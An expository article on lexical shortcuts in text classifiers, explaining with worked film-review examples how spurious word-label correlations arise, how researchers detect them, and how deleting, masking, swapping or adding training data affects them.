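# Removing lexical shortcuts by editing training data, and why the shortcuts must be known first

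## Lexical shortcuts and the two kinds of edit

A text classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. Developers usually build one by collecting texts that people have already labelled and running a training procedure that adjusts the classifier until its outputs match those labels. The classifier learns whatever regularities the collection contains, including accidental ones. If most reviews of horror films in the collection are negative, the word "horror" predicts a negative label there, even though calling a film a horror film is no criticism of it.

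A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on the training data but fails when the data change. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, applied the word to rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. A *lexical shortcut* relies on particular words or short phrases. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, also consider words that predict the label only alongside another word, and pairs of words that predict it only in a certain order. In their example from real data, classifiers trained on film reviews largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains the rating "3 out of 10", even though a "3" means nothing by itself.

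One remedy is to edit the training texts until the word and the label are no longer correlated. An editor can do this in two ways, which require different knowledge.

### What a classifier learns from 200 reviews

Suppose a training set has 200 film reviews. Each contains either "horror" or "romantic", but not both, and some of the horror reviews also contain "ghost".

| Reviews containing | Negative | Positive | Total |
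|---|---|---|---|
| "horror" | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| "horror" and "ghost" | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| "horror" without "ghost" | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| "romantic" | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A classifier that ignored the opinions in the reviews and used only the genre word, labeling horror "negative" and romantic "positive", would get 160 of the 200 reviews right, an accuracy of 80%.

"Ghost" is a harder case. Naive Bayes, one of the simplest text classifiers, treats each word as a separate piece of evidence and multiplies the odds accordingly. "Horror" occurs in 80 of the 100 negative reviews and 20 of the 100 positive ones, so it multiplies the odds of "negative" by four. "Ghost" occurs in 48 and 12, so it does the same. A review with both words therefore gets odds of 16 to 1, or about a 94% chance of being negative, when the true share is 80%. Logistic regression, which fits the weights of all the words together,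 would give "ghost" no weight, because horror reviews are 80% negative with or without it. But "ghost" is only redundant, and if someone deleted "horror" and "romantic" from every review, it would still separate a group that is 80% negative from a remainder that is 37% negative (52 of 140).

Words like "dull" and "gripping" are better evidence in the reviews. A *robust feature* is a part of the text that bears on the correct label and keeps the same relation to it when the data change. "Dull" counts against a film in any genre. But if it appeared in 40 negative reviews and 10 positive ones, it would have the same four-to-one ratio as "horror", and a classifier could not distinguish the two words by their counts. The difference appears when the classifier moves to different data, such as a site for horror enthusiasts where 80 of 100 horror reviews are positive and the genre rule gets only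 20 right.

Real classifiers pick up such words. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, trained linear classifiers on reviews from the film site IMDb and found "horror", "script" and "minutes" among the strongest signs of a negative review, and "romantic" and "life" among the signs of a positive one. They also had people rewrite reviews to reverse the verdict, then trained classifiers on the original reviews with the rewritten passages removed. What remained was compatible with either verdict. Even so, three of the simpler classifiers scored between 57.8% and 60.2% on intact test reviews, where guessing gives 50%. BERT, a larger network already trained on a great deal of general text, scored 49.2%. The leftover words therefore carry a fairly weak signal that not every classifier can use.

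### Why ordinary training leaves the rule in place

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the classifier's outputs are from the labels. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that the classifier gets examples and labels but no explanation of why each label is correct. The genre rule reduces the loss, so training strengthens it.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, show this in a small mathematical model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has robust features, drawn from a normal distribution centred on y·μ_r, and spurious features, drawn from one centred on y·μ_s. The only difference between the two groups is that the link between the spurious features and y may change in later data. With unlimited training examples, the best linear predictor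 in the least-squares sense has the weights

ŵ = Cov(x, x)⁻¹ μ,

where x lists all the features and μ puts μ_r and μ_s end to end. If the features are independent of one another once the label is fixed, each weight is proportional to that feature's mean divided by its variance, whichever group it belongs to. The predictor one actually wants has zero weight on the spurious features. More data from the same source will never lead to it, because the two groups play the same part in that source.

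The usual test does not reveal the problem either. Developers normally test on a random portion of the collection that they held back from training, and in a random portion of the 200 reviews, "horror" still appears mostly in negative ones. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. It did very well on new pictures laid out the same way but did no better than random guessing once the shapes moved. An *out-of-distribution test*, which uses data from a different source than the training data, can expose a rule like this.

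Bastings and colleagues showed that a text classifier can learn a shortcut with little effect on its ordinary test accuracy. They added examples to three datasets in which artificial marker words determined the label. The resulting classifiers scored at least 99.7% on test sets where only the markers predicted the label, so they had learned the rule. On the ordinary test sets, their accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points on average.

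A classifier can rely on a shortcut even when another feature predicts the label perfectly. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples with the standard loss. One feature always matched the label. The shortcut matched it 90% of the time in training but was ten times larger in scale, and 298 other features were pure noise. The classifier reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% on test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

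Many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and this kind of training tends towards the smallest weights that still classify every example with a fixed safety margin. A feature on a large scale needs only a small weight, so the classifier can keep its weights small by relying on the shortcut. The shortcut gets about a tenth of the training examples wrong, and the classifier corrects those by memorising their noise, which doesn't help on new examples. The proof assumes that the shortcut's scale is large enough, to represent networks' tendency to learn shortcuts first, so it doesn't show that a classifier will rely on every shortcut.

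*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) suggests on theoretical grounds that the training procedure matters as well. Networks first learn the features that explain more of the variance in the data, which gives shortcuts an early advantage. Computing each update from the whole dataset then favours the shortcut, while small random batches favour the intended features. This result assumes that a network contains separate subnetworks for different features. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the basic difficulty in fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a narrower task, where the updates cannot separate what made the task learnable from what merely accompanied it.

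### What makes an association spurious

Kaushik and colleagues use causality to distinguish "horror" from "dull", which the counts cannot do. An association is spurious when it comes from confounding, such as a cause shared by the word and the label, and not from an effect of one on the other. The practical test is to change the word and check whether the correct label changes. Changing "horror" to "romantic" in a negative review of a dull horror film leaves the review negative, but changing "dull" to "gripping" does not.

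In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) turn the test into a requirement on the classifier. Let Z be the information that should not matter, here the genre, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had been z, with all else left alone. A classifier f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

They also describe two ways in which genre and verdict can become linked. Fans of romantic comedies may rate all films higher than fans of horror do. Or the collection may be selective. If it includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films attract that many, then horror will be associated with praise. The two mechanisms link the word "horror" to opposite labels, which is a good reason not to trust either link in new data.

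*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows that a word can correlate with a review's verdict without affecting it, and can affect the verdict without correlating with it. In its artificial reviews of pizza and sushi, praised pizza and panned sushi each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the opposite combinations each have (1 − α)/4. The 200 film reviews have the same structure with α = 0.6. Setting α to zero removes the link between the food and the verdict, but "delicious" still goes with praise, as it should. Negation can produce the second case. If reviewers use "wasn't" as often as "was" in both praise and complaint, neither the verb nor the adjective correlates with the verdict, yet changing either one reverses it.

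Eisenstein argues that nobody can call a correlation spurious in a useful sense without knowledge of the task. He was answering *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021), which argues that all correlations between simple features and labels in language understanding are spurious, since a classifier can use them to avoid the need to understand. On that view, "pizza" and "amazing" are equally spurious cues in "the pizza was amazing". Eisenstein replies that one can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hardly any who use "amazing" as a complaint. His account is more helpful for editing data because it separates the words that can change without affecting the label from those that can't.

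Some words do not fit neatly into either group. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, score a word on two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if another word replaced it. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text without it would produce the label. A director's name in a film review is low on both. "Not" is often necessary but seldom sufficient. A reader needs it to label "the film is not good" correctly, but plenty of favourable reviews also contain it. The rule "not means negative" ignores the rest of the sentence, so it is a shortcut even though "not" affects the label. An editor therefore cannot simply replace "not" and keep the old label.

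### One sentence edited two ways

A *label-preserving edit* changes the suspected shortcut words without changing the correct label. A *label-flipping edit* changes the robust features slightly so that a different label becomes correct, and leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

| Version | Sentence | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | This horror film is dull from start to finish. | Negative |
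| Label-preserving edit | This romantic film is dull from start to finish. | Negative |
| Label-flipping edit | This horror film is gripping from start to finish. | Positive |

Adding either new sentence to the training set weakens the genre rule, because the first is a negative review containing "romantic" and the second is a positive review containing "horror".

The label-preserving edit requires knowing that "horror" is a shortcut word. It doesn't require understanding the review's verdict, so a program with a word list could do it. But if the list omits "ghost", 48 of the 60 reviews containing that word will still be negative. The label-flipping edit doesn't require a list of shortcut words. The editor changes "dull" because it makes the review negative, and leaves "horror" and "ghost" in a review that now has the opposite label. The editor does need to know what decides the label, and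 a rewrite that changes only some of what decides it can create new problems.

### Sentence pairs, and shortcuts wider than a word

Much of the research uses a second task, *natural language inference* (NLI). The classifier receives two texts, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and must predict whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. In an example from Kaushik and colleagues, the premise is that some students are inside a lecture hall. This entails "Students are indoors" and contradicts "Students are on the soccer field", and it would be neutral towards a hypothesis that the students are bored. Changing the first hypothesis to the second is a label-flipping edit.

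In SNLI, a standard natural language inference (NLI) dataset, the correct label depends on how a hypothesis relates to a premise. Kaushik and colleagues still got 69% accuracy from a classifier given only the hypotheses, compared with 34.7% for always choosing the most common label. This was partly because the people who wrote the hypotheses often produced contradictions by negating the premise, so words like "not" became clues to the label.

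A clue in the data does not prove that a given classifier uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, report that in MNLI, another large NLI collection, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present as when it is absent, but they stress that this number cannot show whether BERT relies on the word. To test each candidate pattern, they edited it out while preserving the meaning and checked whether the prediction changed. BERT depended on nine of ten patterns in MNLI, and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on six. On sentiment data they found no pattern that the classifiers exploited. The counts for "horror" thus show what a simple classifier would learn from those 200 reviews, and a pretrained one may rely on the word less.

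A lexical shortcut depends on particular words, whereas a *conceptual shortcut* depends on a topic or idea that many different words can express. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a conceptual shortcut. A classifier trained on mostly favourable reviews of burgers and salsa labels a complaint about a "Thai steak" positive, although neither "Thai" nor "steak" occurred in its training examples.

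## Finding out which words are shortcuts

Someone has to decide that "horror" is a shortcut word before an editor can replace it in a negative review and keep the label. Real datasets don't come with a list of shortcut words, and SNLI alone has a vocabulary of about 28,000 words. Researchers have drawn up lists from their own knowledge of a task, word counts, the workings of a trained classifier, comparisons between datasets, and suggestions by a language model. Most of these methods are good at finding words that predict the label, but it is much harder to tell which of those words should not predict it.

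### Starting from knowledge of the task

Sometimes the shortcut words are obvious. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) uses a collection of biographies in which a classifier must tell surgeons from other physicians. An earlier team had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the collection so that gendered words would predict the occupation. It is clear without statistics that "she" or "Mr" should not determine whether someone is classified as a surgeon, so the earlier team wrote the list of shortcut words by hand.

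When the list is less obvious, developers often read the examples that a classifier got wrong and look for something they share. Wang and colleagues describe a review that calls Spielberg "a great spinner of a yarn" but adds that this time he didn't do it for the reviewer, which the classifier labels positive. A developer might suspect the director's name, but "great" could equally be responsible, and the developer can't tell which from one mistake. Developers also find only the patterns they think to look for.

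The opposite approach is to list the genuine words and distrust the rest. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, tried this as a baseline, using two published lexicons with a total of 2,724 positive and 5,078 negative words. The resulting classifiers scored about 0.05 to 0.2 lower than those built with their own method. The lexicons omitted "typo", which is a real complaint about an e-book, and couldn't account for how the meaning of "joke" changes with context, from praise for a funny man to an insult in "This movie is a joke".

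### What word counts can show

Counting requires no such foresight. *Competency Problems* offers a test that any developer can run on every word in a collection. Suppose a word occurs in n texts and a share p̂ of them have a given label. Let p₀ be the share one would expect if the word carried no information about the label. Then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce. Suppose half of all texts are negative, and a word occurs in 100 texts, 80 of them negative. The gap is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the standard error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, so z = 0.3/0.05 = 6.

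A developer who tests thousands of words will find some high scores by luck, so the threshold has to be strict. The paper uses the Bonferroni correction, dividing a significance level of 0.01 by the 28,000 words in the SNLI vocabulary, which gives a threshold z of about 5.

Earlier studies mostly used pointwise mutual information, which compares p̂ with the label's overall share but does not account for n. A word that occurs once, in a negative review, gets the highest possible score for "negative", so those studies had to add arbitrary cut-offs for rare words. The z-statistic takes frequency into account. With two equally common labels, a word that appears in 100 texts needs a 75% share to reach z = 5, but a word that appears in 10,000 texts needs only 52.5%.

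The test therefore flags ordinary words. In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the two highest scores for the neutral label, and "there" has the highest for entailment. An experiment in the paper tested whether such mild associations affect a classifier by giving single-word inputs to ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. Compared with the 50 words with the lowest z-scores for a label, the 50 with the highest raised the label's predicted probability by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. However, one-word inputs are unnatural, and a classifier may treat the same words differently inside a sentence.

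The paper also models how such an association can arise. Suppose "horror" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, but the collection process discards each positive review containing the word with probability r. The negative share of the remaining reviews with "horror" is then 1/(2 − r). This share would be 80% if three in four such positive reviews were discarded (r = 0.75). Collecting four times as many reviews leaves the share at 80% and doubles z from 6 to 12.

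### Why "horror" and "dreadful" tie

Suppose "dreadful" also occurs in 100 of the 200 film reviews from the earlier example, and 80 of those 100 are negative. The scores for "dreadful", "ghost" and "dull" are as follows.

| Word | Reviews containing it | Negative | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| "horror" | 100 | 80 | 6.0 |
| "dreadful" | 100 | 80 | 6.0 |
| "ghost" | 60 | 48 | 4.6 |
| "dull" | 50 | 40 | 4.2 |

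"Horror" and "dreadful" get the same score because their counts are the same and the formula uses nothing else. Pointwise mutual information, the odds ratio and any other measure computed from these counts would also score them equally. "Ghost" even ranks above "dull", although it merely accompanies "horror". Counts from one dataset cannot show whether a word that predicts the label should do so.

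An editor who trusted the ranking would replace "dreadful" with a neutral word and keep the negative label, even though the review might then have nothing negative in it.

*Competency Problems* treats every such correlation as spurious, which makes the tie harmless by its own definition, but even that paper makes exceptions. In one of its tasks, a classifier decides whether a phrase belongs to a verb ("ate spaghetti with forks") or to a noun ("ate spaghetti with meatballs"). The combination of "have" and "of" predicts the answer almost perfectly, because "of" attaches to "have" only in archaic or odd constructions. The paper concludes from knowledge of English grammar that this correlation is not an artifact, although the score alone would mark the pair as suspect.

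### Holding the rest of the sentence still

Wang and Culotta separate such words by looking at their surroundings. Ideally one would swap a word in many sentences and ask people whether the label changes. They approximate this with sentences already in the collection:

1. They train an ordinary classifier and take the words with the largest weights.
2. For each sentence s containing such a word w, they take the five words on either side of w and search for the most similar context in a sentence without w. They judge similarity with BERT.
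3. They compare the labels of the two sentences, counting positive as +1 and negative as −1.

The average difference over the N sentences that contain w is

τ_w = (1/N) Σ (y_s − y_s*),

where s* is the best match for s. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" occurs in a positive sentence, and its match has "rare" instead of "refreshing" and a negative label, so this pair contributes 2. "Under the direction of Spielberg" matches "under the direction of Kevin", both are positive, and the pair contributes 0. In the same way, a "horror film is dull" sentence would match a "romantic film is dull" sentence with the same label, while the match for a "dreadful" sentence might well be a favourable one.

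The average is unreliable when the collection contains no close match. Wang and Culotta found that words with similar averages could differ in how closely their contexts matched, and that this closeness helped distinguish spurious words from genuine ones. They therefore trained a second classifier to label words, rather than reviews, as spurious or genuine, using several measures of the matches and the word's weight in the original classifier. Two people labeled between 113 and 264 words per dataset to train it, and agreed on 96% of them.

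The word classifier was moderately accurate, as measured by the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen spurious word as more suspect than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. The classifier scored 0.776 on IMDb sentences, 0.657 on Kindle reviews, 0.823 on toxic comments from Wikipedia and 0.686 on toxic tweets. The test was fairly hard because all the candidate words were already strongly associated with a label. Many of the mistakes involved genuine words that were too rare to have good matches.

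The human labels can also serve more than one dataset. A word classifier trained on Kindle words scored 0.741 on IMDb words. One trained on IMDb words scored 0.699 on Kindle words, slightly better than the one trained on Kindle words. The results for toxicity are less clear, because the paper's table shows an improvement on tweets but its text describes a decline.

An imperfect list can still be useful. When Wang and Culotta removed words from the review classifier, starting with the most suspect, its score rose by up to 20 points on IMDb sentences where the shortcut pointed to the wrong label, and by up to 30 on Kindle. The score fell by about 20 points on sentences where the shortcut pointed to the right label.

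### Looking inside the trained classifier

The methods so far mostly study the data. An *attribution method* instead takes one prediction by a trained classifier and scores how much each input word influenced it. This can reveal that a classifier ignores a word despite its high z-score. But the scores are useful only if they reflect what the classifier does, and different methods often disagree. Bastings and colleagues show a film review for which one method ranks "eastwood" as the most influential word, another ranks it in the middle and two rank it last. A developer would learn very little from these scores about whether actors' names sway the classifier.

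Their planted marker words make it possible to check the methods. A classifier trained without the added examples could label them no better than chance, so any faithful ranking should put the markers first. Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the share of top-ranked words that were markers, using the top word for a one-word shortcut and the top two for a two-word shortcut. The table gives results for BERT and for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. The easier case uses a single marker in short film reviews. In the harder case, the marker affects the label only if a second marker is present, and the reviews are about ten times as long.

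| Attribution method | BERT, easier | BERT, harder | LSTM, easier | LSTM, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

Some of the failures come from small details of the calculation. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each number. The method then has to combine the gradient's entries into one score. Suppose the gradient for a marker is (3, −3). Its mean is zero because the two entries cancel, but its length is √18, or about 4.2. Averaging would therefore rank an influential word last. Multiplying the gradient by the word's own numbers and adding the products can produce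 the same cancellation.

Integrated gradients average the gradient over a series of steps from an empty baseline to the real text. They are meant to help with well-trained classifiers, whose gradients can be close to zero even for important words. The result depends heavily on the baseline. In BERT's easier case, precision was 0.29 with a baseline of zeros and 0.71 with the placeholder that BERT uses for a hidden word. LIME instead hides random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output. It needs many trials, and increasing them from 100 to 1,000 helped most with long texts and two-word shortcuts.

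When a shortcut consists of two words, a method may find one marker and miss the other, which gives a precision of 0.5. The length of the gradient scored close to that for the LSTM in most of these tests. Success on single-word shortcuts is a poor guide to success on two-word ones. Gradient times input had perfect precision on every single-marker test with the LSTM, but only 0.35 with two markers. Bastings and colleagues recommend the length of the gradient for BERT, though they trained each classifier only once and planted artificial markers, so other shortcuts could give different results.

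Even a perfect attribution method would leave "horror" and "dreadful" tied. If a classifier relies on both words, both deserve a high score.

Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, look instead at which words the classifier represents similarly. They observed that spurious correlations pull words with unrelated meanings together, and they used this to build a measure for detecting spurious words. By this reasoning, "horror" is suspect if the classifier places it near "dreadful" and "boring", whereas "dreadful" belongs near "boring" anyway. The measure can distinguish "horror" from "dreadful" because it draws on what the words mean.

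### Comparing datasets and trying synonyms

Wang and colleagues begin with attribution and then add two checks to filter out the genuine words. Their procedure for sentiment has three steps:

1. They run a BERT classifier on a collection and record how much attention it pays to each word, meaning the weight that the word receives when the network combines the text into a summary for the final decision. They average this over all the sentences, weight it by the predicted probability, and lower the scores of rare words.
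2. They run the same classifier on a second collection for the same task, rescale both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, and subtract one from the other. Words that matter only in the first collection move to the top.
3. They replace each remaining candidate with synonyms and measure how much the classifier's accuracy changes. They drop the candidates for which it hardly changes.

The second step can separate "dreadful" from "horror", because "dreadful" should matter in both restaurant and film reviews, whereas "horror" should matter only in film reviews. But "delicious" also matters in only one of the two, and it is a good reason to call a restaurant review positive. The third step is meant to avoid mistaking such words for shortcuts, by replacing them with synonyms. A classifier that relies on the meaning of "delicious" should give the same answer for "tasty", whereas one that relies on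 the word itself may not. In one kitchen review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

Wang and colleagues evaluated each step by showing the top words, with sample sentences, to three crowd workers, who judged whether each word determined the sentiment. A word counted as a true shortcut if it did not. The table gives the share of true shortcuts among the top 50 words.

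| Collection | After attention | After comparison | After synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp, mostly restaurants | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

Attribution alone is a poor way to find shortcuts in film reviews, since 49 of the 50 most influential words in the first column bear on the verdict. Even after all three steps, about two thirds of the words on the SST-2 list did so, and an editor who changed them all would damage many reviews. The kitchen list was much better and included many brand names, such as "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex".

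These figures don't measure how many shortcuts the procedure missed. The biographies of surgeons and physicians provide some evidence, because their forbidden words are known. Nine of the 12 forbidden words appeared among the top 50 words, and six among the top ten.

Both filters rest on assumptions that can fail. Ravuru and Srivastava object that the comparison works only if the shortcut is absent from one of the collections, which is rarely true when both come from the same annotation procedure. If the writers of two NLI datasets both produced contradictions by adding "not", the comparison would make "not" look genuine. The synonym check can miss a shortcut if the classifier has learned to associate horror films in general with negative reviews, because it may then react to "slasher" just as it does to "horror".

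### Patterns longer than a word

A list of single words also misses shortcuts that depend on a combination of words. In *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022) search for these by learning a grammar from the dataset. The grammar is a set of rules, each with a probability, that build sentences out of categories. The program learns the rules without using the labels. It then parses every text into a tree and measures how much the presence of each tree fragment reveals about the label. Fragments in the same category form a group that a person can read.

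In IMDb, one category generated ratings such as "4/10" and "10 / 10", but also "my grade : f" and "my vote is eight", which a count of single words would split across many entries. The main group of negative ratings appeared in 429 training reviews, 96.8% of them negative. Another category contained names. Reviews that mentioned names from the group including Steven Seagal and Uwe Boll were 95.5% negative, while those that mentioned names from the group including Walter Matthau and James Stewart were 88.6% positive.

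For pairs of texts, Friedman and colleagues use a grammar that generates both sentences at once and aligns their parts. In SNLI, when the subject was replaced with an opposite, as in "man" and "woman", the label was contradiction in 91.1% of cases. When an adjective such as "tall" or "sad" was added, the label was neutral in 72.1%. Alignment makes a pattern more precise than word co-occurrence does, because "man" in the premise and "human" in the hypothesis also occur together in "A man is feeding ducks" and "A man is feeding a human", where the two words do not refer to the same thing.

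BERT's errors followed these patterns. On examples with opposite verbs, such as "standing" and "sitting", it was right 99.4% of the time when the example had the usual label and 55.6% of the time when it did not. BERT was more accurate on examples with the usual label for all 12 SNLI patterns tested. To see what the patterns could trigger, Friedman and colleagues took contradictions that BERT had classified correctly and added an adjective to the hypothesis, such as changing "man" to "sad man" in a sentence about a man photographing a wedding. The pairs remained contradictions, but in 45.6% of cases at least one such edit made BERT answer "neutral".

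The method takes a lot of computation for sentence pairs, and a length limit excluded about 20% of SNLI. It also doesn't separate shortcuts from words that legitimately indicate the label, since the most informative IMDb patterns included ordinary words of praise and complaint. Friedman and colleagues intend the output as a summary from which a person who knows the task can pick out the undesirable patterns.

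### Patterns proposed by a language model

UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's system, automates the search for candidate shortcuts and then tests whether a classifier depends on them. A language model reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that the task does not logically require. It must write each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text. One program checks whether a hypothesis contains "never", "no", "not" or a similar word. Another checks whether more than half the words in the shorter of two texts also occur in the other.

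Because the patterns are programs, the system can run them on the whole sample, which for MNLI was 5,000 examples, and count the results. The language model proposed 625 patterns, and removing duplicates and repairing or discarding faulty programs left 172. UNMASK then tested each pattern for a link with a label on one part of the data, repeated the test on the rest, and kept the ten highest-scoring patterns. Like the z-statistic, these tests show only that the patterns predict labels.

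UNMASK next looks at examples that contain a pattern but have a different label from the one it usually accompanies, and checks whether the classifier still predicts the usual label too often. If so, GPT-4o makes a small edit that removes the pattern and is meant to preserve the correct label. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the meaning. Failed edits are retried. UNMASK counts a pattern as exploited if the edits cause a statistically significant drop in the predicted probability of the pattern's usual label. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label.

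For MNLI, the largest effect came from an overlap of more than two words between premise and hypothesis. Removing that overlap lowered the predicted probability of entailment by 15 percentage points on average. BERT exploited three patterns that RoBERTa did not, all involving contradiction.

The pattern with the strongest link to a label failed the test on both classifiers. When the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no", the odds of contradiction are about ten times as high. Ravuru and Srivastava take the failure as evidence that classifiers can ignore even strong correlations, but this evidence is weak. The edits still lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points on average, and the pattern occurred in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few cases for a clear result.

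The sentiment results show how edits can separate a word from its meaning. UNMASK's candidates for IMDb were groups of words such as "excellent" and "terrible", all strongly linked to a label. Removing these words while keeping the sentiment changed BERT's predictions by only 0.67 points on average. By this test, BERT exploited none of the patterns. It does not depend on a particular word like "dreadful", since it still recognises the complaint in other words. But the candidates were all words of praise or complaint, with no genres, names or ratings like "3 out of 10", so the result does not show whether BERT relies on a genre word like "horror".

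UNMASK's results on toxic comments raise the opposite problem. People had already labelled the comments for eight demographic identities, and UNMASK's patterns, found without using those labels, recovered all but "male" and "female". The ten single words with the highest pointwise mutual information were all insults and recovered none of the identities. UNMASK also found that BERT and RoBERTa relied on frequent use of "you" and on derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing the derogatory terms had the largest effect, lowering the predicted probability of toxicity by about 66 percentage points. However, calling someone an idiot is arguably part of what makes a comment toxic. An edit can show that a classifier depends on a word, but someone still has to judge whether the word bears on the correct label.

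When several patterns occur in one text, UNMASK usually removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each. Because every pattern must run as a program on the surface of the text, the system cannot find shortcuts based on topic or style. Zhou and colleagues had earlier studied topic-based shortcuts by labelling the concepts in a text.

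## Deleting, masking or swapping the shortcut words

A developer who has a list of shortcut words can break the link between those words and the label in four ways, without changing the labels. Suppose the list for the 200 film reviews contains "horror" and "romantic" but omits "ghost".

1. *Delete.* The editor removes both words from every review.
2. *Mask.* The editor replaces both words with the same placeholder, which can be a meaningless symbol or the name of a category, such as GENRE.
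3. *Swap.* The editor exchanges each word for the other, so "This horror film is dull" becomes "This romantic film is dull". The swapped reviews can join the originals as extra copies, or the editor can swap a random half of the reviews and add nothing.
4. *Add.* The editor finds new texts that use each word with its rarer label, here 60 more positive horror reviews and 60 more negative romantic ones.

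The table shows how many negative and positive reviews contain each word afterwards.

| Edit | Reviews | "horror" (neg. / pos.) | "ghost" (neg. / pos.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 80 / 20 | 48 / 12 |
| Delete both genre words | 200 | 0 / 0 | 48 / 12 |
| Replace both with GENRE | 200 | 0 / 0 | 48 / 12 |
| Add swapped copies | 400 | 100 / 100 | 96 / 24 |
| Swap a random half | 200 | about 50 / 50 | 48 / 12 |
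| Add 120 new reviews | 320 | 80 / 80 | 48 / 48 at best |

If a copy of each review is added with "horror" and "romantic" swapped, "horror" appears in the original horror reviews, 80 negative and 20 positive, and in the copies of the romantic reviews, 20 negative and 80 positive. Each word then appears in 100 negative and 100 positive texts, so neither predicts the label.

Of the reviews that contain "ghost", 80% are still negative, because each one now has a copy with the same label. "Ghost" was redundant while "horror" predicted the label, but logistic regression would now ignore "horror" and rely on "ghost". That rule gets 68% of the reviews right, compared with 80% for the old genre rule, so the classifier still has a shortcut, though a weaker one, in a word that nobody listed. Deleting or masking the genre words has the same effect.

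Adding new reviews can work better. If the 60 new positive horror reviews mention ghosts as often as the old ones did, 36 of them contain the word, and "ghost" is then in 48 negative and 48 positive reviews. Real reviews also contain other words that usually accompany "horror", including ones the developer never thought of. But someone has to find and label these reviews. If a program writes them from a template that doesn't mention ghosts, "ghost" is still in 48 negative and only 12 positive reviews.

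A list can also omit a shortcut word. If the editor masks "horror" but not "romantic", the mask appears in the same 80 negative and 20 positive reviews as "horror" did, so a classifier can use it in the same way. Deleting only "horror" also fails, because every review in this collection has one of the two words and a classifier can treat the absence of "romantic" as a sign of a horror film.

### Which edit suits which word

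Deletion works best for material the sentence can do without, such as a "!!" at the end. It is less suitable for a word with a grammatical role. Deleting "horror" from "This horror film is dull" leaves a complete sentence, but deleting it from "I usually love horror" leaves "I usually love", which has no object.

If a word is deleted or masked, the classifier never sees it during training. A simple classifier that counts words will then have no weight for "horror" and will ignore it in new reviews. A pretrained network already has some representation of "horror", and nothing in the edited data teaches it to disregard the word. It is therefore safer to make the same deletion or replacement in every new text before classifying it. Swapping doesn't have this problem, because the classifier sees "horror" equally often with both labels.

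Category names are useful for large groups of words, such as the names of directors, where pairing each word with a counterpart would be laborious. They keep the sentence grammatical and show that it mentions a person, but they can remove too much information. In fact verification, a classifier decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, and it may learn that claims about certain people are usually false. Replacing every name with PERSON prevents this, but it also makes evidence about Marie Curie appear to support the same claim about Charles Darwin. Numbered placeholders solve this problem if the same name always gets the same number. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019) gives an example in which "Mary likes her mother Jan" becomes "E1 likes his father E2", which swaps the gender and hides the names but keeps the two people distinct.

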